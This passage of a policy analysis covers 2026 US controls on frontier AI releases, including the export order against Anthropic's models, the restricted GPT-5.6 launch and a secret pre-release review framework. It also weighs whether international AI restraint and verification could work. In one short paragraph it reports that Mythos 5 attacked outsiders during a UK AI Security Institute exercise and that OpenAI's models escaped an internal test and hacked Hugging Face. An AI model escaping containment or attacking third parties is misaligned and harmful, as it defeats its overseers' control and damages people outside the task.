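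Commerce could reply that selling access to a model gives away some of its technology, because rivals can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers should not count as a controlled release just because rivals can use them for distillation.

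No court is known to have settled the question. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to strike down the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide.

The doubtful legal basis did little to weaken the government's position at the time. A company that believes such an order is unlawful must still obey it while suing or risk prosecution, and a lawsuit can easily last longer than a model stays at the frontier. Commerce could also act alone. Kessler told Congress that these letters, unlike licence decisions, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

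### GPT-5.6 and the question of permission

The US government got OpenAI to limit a model release just by asking. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied on June 26, giving access to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including people defending computer networks.

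CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model generally on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. News reports described the release as having a green light from the government. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted."

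That was legally correct, since OpenAI could have launched without asking anyone. But OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models in an afternoon. When a member of Congress asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

In mid-July, CNBC reported that officials had also taken over deciding who received new models early, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. According to one source in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the decisions would run through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The White House again denied that it approved releases.

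### The August framework

On August 4 officials showed AI companies the finished framework but did not publish it. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes its contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Several offices share the review, and no single agency is in charge.

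The framework exempts open-weight models wherever they come from and states that it places no restriction on them once they are public. The likely reason is competition with China, according to TechCentral.ie. Mitchell (2026) reported the next day, in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, that officials had told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open models.

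Oddly, the exemption means that a company that only sells access to a model faces a month of review, while one that irreversibly publishes the weights faces none. Even without the exemption, a voluntary framework would have done little about Chinese developers, since they have no reason to seek Washington's goodwill. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

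Smaller American developers complained that they could not find out what the framework required, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). On September 1, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, arguing that disclosing some of them could cause "grave damage to national security".

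The White House withheld the records but had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that, according to the list, the framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records, dated from June 25 to September 17, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. These messages are hard to reconcile with the White House's position that the company alone decides the scope of a release. The companies did have some say, because officials chose the partners from customer lists the companies had submitted. No court is known to have ruled on whether the government may keep the records secret.

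### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single government step amounts to licensing. But he argues that the steps together do, because they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He used the same label in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

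The label fits the Anthropic case exactly, because the company needed a licence for 18 days. It fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI agreed to a request, though under an obvious threat. The arrangement is worse than ordinary licensing in that developers cannot be sure which models are covered or what would satisfy the officials, whereas licence applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal.

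Such a system is easy to abuse. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one political party's national committee an advanced model before an election and denying it to the other. Anthropic's history with the government adds to the suspicion. Earlier in 2026, the administration declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The judge in that separate case called the government's record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). This does not prove the export controls were retaliation, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

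Companies are reluctant to press for clearer rules. Industry representatives told Politico they feared that pushing the White House for answers could lead to export controls on them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, blamed what he called an "almost vibes-based system" on the administration's failure to hire experts beforehand. He also described an almost complete moratorium on new releases, but it ended within two weeks.

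Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The administration has a reasonable case for keeping its hacking tests classified, since a published test could help attackers and let developers train models to pass it. Its reason for keeping the framework's legal authority secret is much less clear.

### Control without evidence of safety

Within five hours, the government stopped a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and it held back another for 13 days. A few domestic developers that keep their weights private are therefore easy to find and stop, as expected from the replies to the argument from tracking. But both companies chose to cooperate, so the episode does not show what would happen if one resisted.

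It is much less clear whether the public became safer. If Anthropic is right that other public models could find the same flaws, removing Fable 5 achieved very little. The removal also took a useful tool away from defenders, including those in allied countries. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that cutting off allies damaged the administration's own plan to persuade other countries to rely on American AI.

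The limited releases have a better rationale, because they gave the operators of critical infrastructure a head start over attackers. Open models trail the frontier by about three months, and a full 30-day review would add substantially to that time if the partners used it to fix flaws. Nobody has published evidence of how much they fixed in June and July.

The restrictions did not apply to Chinese developers. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 eight days after the general release of GPT-5.6. Gioino (2026) reported that Senate Democrats claimed the administration's "unfocused, ad hoc approach" was driving American companies towards cheaper Chinese models, though the lower price alone may explain the shift.

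The review also concentrates on what customers might do with a model, which is only part of the danger. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a UK AI Security Institute exercise within weeks of its return, although its cyber safeguards were off. In the same period, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. In August, officials encouraged developers to submit models as close to public release as possible, which would be too late to prevent an escape during internal testing.

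## Can one country's rules work if others do not follow?

The US government could take Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, but it had no such power over Moonshot's Kimi K3. Koonin expects this limit to last. He argues that states will not restrain AI development together, partly because AI work is hard to detect, and he gives two other reasons. He adds that a developer could escape even its own country's rules.

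### Would states keep a costly promise?

Koonin's argument from self-interest has three premises:

1. States keep international agreements while compliance is cheap, and abandon them when it becomes expensive.
2. Restraint in AI is expensive, because AI brings military power as well as wealth.
3. Outsiders could see whether open societies complied, but not whether authoritarian states did.
4. Therefore an agreement would hold back the states that honour it and leave their rivals free, which is worse than having no agreement.

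His main comparison is with climate policy, where governments made promises at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, then withdrew, revised their targets or missed them. He expects AI to go worse because cheating may give a state an advantage in intelligence, cyber operations and logistics, whereas cheating on emissions only saves it money.

The first premise is roughly right, but an agreement can change countries' incentives to comply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every member of the United Nations eventually did. Koonin could reply that affordable substitutes made this an easy case. Belfield proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement" for AI, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier developers.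 That would be a strong incentive for most countries, but a weaker one for China, which is building its own chip industry.

The second premise depends on what leaders think winning would bring. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the usual view that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone loses. Hypothetical scores can illustrate what follows if this view is correct, and what changes if racing alone is also dangerous.

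| One country's score | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: slow | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 1 |
| Racing alone is dangerous: slow | 3 | 0 |
| Racing alone is dangerous: race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. Trusting the rival to slow does not remove the reason to race, so an agreement holds only if cheating brings a penalty worth more than one point, such as losing access to chips. In the second game, a country that races alone may build something it cannot control, so it scores only 2, compared with 3 if both slow. If q is the chance that the rival slows, a country scores 3q on average by slowing and q + 1 by racing. Slowing is better when q is above one half, so inspections could be enough if they make each side confident that the other will slow.

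Koonin assumes the first game. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* is closer to the second. It argues that no responsible country wants a catastrophe and that self-preservation may make cooperation possible. Both can be right about different dangers. Neither government gains if terrorists use an AI model to make a pathogen, but either could gain a great deal from better military planning.

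### Would voters give up the benefits?

Suppose states did reach an agreement. Koonin argues that domestic politics would then undo it:

1. AI already benefits people in almost every field, from medicine to farming.
2. The people who benefit will oppose restraint, and they are far more numerous than the weapons scientists and contractors who had a stake in nuclear arms.
3. No administration can resist such a broad group indefinitely.
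4. Therefore restraint on AI development will not last.

Investors' exposure to AI strengthens his case. Axios estimates that expectations about AI influence about 40% of the American stock market, and says a record third of the country's wealth is in those shares.

However, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 partly because of concern about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk cites from the *Financial Times*. Koonin anticipated this objection and thinks popular opposition concerns how people use AI and how much energy it takes, not whether the United States should lead in developing it. But frontier training needs enormous data centres, so voters who block them slow development whatever their reasons.

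His argument is most persuasive against a long general halt. If a rule delayed the next frontier model, oncologists could still use the models they already have. Since 1962, American patients have had to wait for new drugs to pass trials, and Congress has kept that system. But the longer a delay on AI lasted, the more its opponents could point to benefits that people were missing.

### Could a developer leave?

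Koonin doubts that a supervisor could have as much power over an AI developer as over a bank, because a developer that found supervision intolerable could "relocate, distribute, or open-source".

Relocating a frontier developer would be hard because of what it depends on:

- Chips are concentrated in the United States. It has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel whose report Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A developer could move its headquarters and keep renting American machines, but American law would still apply to the companies that own them.
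- Power takes time to arrange, and the developer would fall behind during the two years or so that a gigawatt-scale site takes to build.
- Staff would have to move too, and rivals at home would try to hire those who didn't want to.
- Capital comes from investors who expect the company to keep growing, which a disruptive move would put at risk.
- Customers remain where they are. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that sells in Europe, wherever it is based, and Congress could write an American law the same way.

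A government could also try to stop a company that moves abroad from taking its model with it. Sending a model's weights abroad is closer to an ordinary export than letting a foreigner use a chatbot is, and the Biden administration's short-lived rule of January 2025 restricted such transfers.

Spreading training across many small sites in several countries would make it much more expensive at frontier scale. Publishing the weights is the most serious of Koonin's three threats, because it takes minutes and nobody can reverse it. But the developer would give away a product that cost billions of dollars, and would still face the same supervisor when it trained its next model. The threat is more believable from a company that is failing or one backed by a government.

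Smaller developers can move much more easily. Founders can also start their companies in another country, and a government might not notice that loss for years.

### What companies have done

None of the three leading developers has moved abroad to escape regulation, so the best evidence comes from other companies. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance started in China in 2017, left when Beijing shut down exchanges there, and later claimed to have no headquarters. It kept serving American customers. Moving delayed enforcement by several years, but in November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to American charges and agreed to pay more than $4 billion.

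A government may try to apply its rules to a company that has moved abroad. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with Chinese export controls.

Companies more often withhold a product from a market than relocate. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July. OpenAI shut off ChatGPT in Italy that spring after an order from the privacy regulator, and restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. In September 2024 Meta refused to license the image-reading versions of its open-weight model Llama 3.2 to people and companies based in the EU. Because the files were public, the restriction did more to protect Meta from legal trouble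 than to keep the models out of Europe.

Sometimes a company obeys one jurisdiction's rules everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. It happens when a market is too big to abandon and making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Apple put USB-C sockets on new iPhones worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline.

For frontier AI, a national rule's effect abroad should depend on the type of rule. A developer trains one model for the whole world, so better security for its weights or a more thorough search for dangerous abilities also protects people in countries that don't require it. Release dates and content filters, however, can differ by country. The American order of June 2026 affected users everywhere only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American.

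### What one country can do alone

| Danger | What one country's rules can do | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with domestic models | Require testing, monitoring and incident reports | Accidents with foreign models |
| Misuse of domestic models | Require customer checks and account bans | Attackers who switch to foreign models |
| Theft of weights | Set and inspect security standards | Theft from foreign developers |
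| Dangerous foreign open-weight models | Strengthen defences and screen DNA orders | The models themselves |
| A race to automate AI research | Slow domestic developers | Rivals who keep going |

The United States can do the most in the first three rows, because all three leading developers are American. The clearest case is protecting model weights from theft. RAND defines five levels of security for weights, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no company met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping the most capable states takes the fourth or fifth level. Koonin's argument from self-interest does not apply here, because a country that imposes strict security preserves its lead over its rivals, and Koonin himself recommends securing weights.

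The policy in the last row puts a country that acts alone at the greatest disadvantage. If Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days delayed each new American model by that long, it would erase most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag behind the frontier. The loss might be smaller, because developers that learn from American models would also have to wait for them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposes ways to slow development through American law alone, but the group's more ambitious plan is international.

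### Rival plans for cooperation

The historian Niall Ferguson proposes the most ambitious diplomacy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, limited only by money and physics. In Koonin's summary, Ferguson draws on the history of nuclear brinkmanship to argue for a rapid détente between the United States and China, built on AI arms control. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the idea in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They attribute the two countries' soaring investment to AI's potential to amplify a state's power. Koonin expects an agreement to fail for the same reason.

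Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, want the United States and its partners to prepare together for hostile uses of AI. According to the Hoover Institution, they envisage three circles of cooperation: the core members of the coalition, the countries and companies that produce AI, and everyone else worried about the risks. They doubt that past arms control is "a very good template for this problem". Such a coalition could start without China's consent, and its defences would help against criminals as well as states. But it would not slow the AI race, and might speed it up if Beijing saw the coalition as a threat.

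Koonin favours agreements to ban a few extreme uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons that kill without real human oversight, the design of biological or chemical weapons, and attacks on the systems that control nuclear arms. States would give up little by accepting such bans, which makes the agreements easier to reach. It also limits what they can achieve, because they would not restrict the development of more capable models.

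In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Military and civilian systems are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that makes military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies would join to keep access to lucrative markets. The plan could reduce the risk of miscalculation between armies, but civilian models can also be dangerous.

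Belfield goes further and proposes an International AI Agency that would set safeguards and monitor whether national regulators enforce them. He expects this to take years or decades. The plan also depends on frontier training continuing to need huge clusters, and Belfield accepts that large efficiency gains or advances in distributed training would make it much less compelling.

### What inspectors would have to check

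To verify a limit on training, inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are, whether anyone has an undeclared data centre, and what the chips in declared data centres are doing. Satellites already help to find undeclared data centres. Belfield describes a proposal for checking declared ones by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an unreported training run would not answer in time. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use but not what it was computing, which partly answers the worry about secrets.

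None of this is ready for a treaty, since location checks remain largely untried and secure operation meters are years away.

A lower compute limit would also be harder to enforce. By the same arithmetic as for the legal thresholds, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 90 days on about 320,000 H100s, drawing some 450 megawatts before cooling. That is nearly four times as many chips as Huawei's Horinger site has, so a violator would need a much larger site or almost a year at Horinger. But if training efficiency triples annually, a limit meant to hold models to the same level of ability would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP within two years. A violator would then need only about 36,000 H100s for a 90-day run, and inspectors would have to find sites one-ninth the size.

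The first US-Soviet agreement on long-range missiles, signed in 1972, limited things that satellites could count, such as silos. A first AI agreement could also start with what satellites can see, by capping or registering very large data centres before anyone is able to inspect a training run.

### Where governments stand

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI development deliberately. This is a significant admission from people who would have to use those tools. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build them, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Their main fear is that AI will design its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including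 Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories have an interest in rules that bind their competitors too, but they are right that a company that slows down alone falls behind. The day after publication, Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development.

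Finland and Norway took up the idea of an international body in September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls on UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross a capability threshold. It also calls for compulsory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore were among the first to sign. Within days, 26 countries supported the call, but neither the United States nor China did, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

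On November 9, governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and the EU hopes the midterm elections have made Washington more open to a global pact.

The Trump administration opposes a global regulator. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The administration prefers partnerships on its own terms, such as Pax Silica, a 24-member group that aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals. Its members include the Netherlands, home of the main maker of chip-printing machines. A chips agreement like Belfield's would need many of the same members,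 but Pax Silica was not designed to restrict training.

China is building its own institution. Twenty-nine countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai on July 16 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Chinese officials present the organization mainly as a way for countries to innovate together. Xi Jinping called for measures against AI risks the same day, but China has not offered to let foreigners inspect its developers.

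The two governments have nevertheless begun to deal directly with each other. After a September summit in Washington, both confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Washington and Moscow set up a similar hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting missiles.

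Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This resembles one of Koonin's narrow agreements, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent also insisted that American developers must keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

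Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their officials may struggle to turn any promise into a working process, because in both countries the people who know how to test frontier models are often not the ones with authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices with some part in the work, none of them clearly in charge of talks with China.
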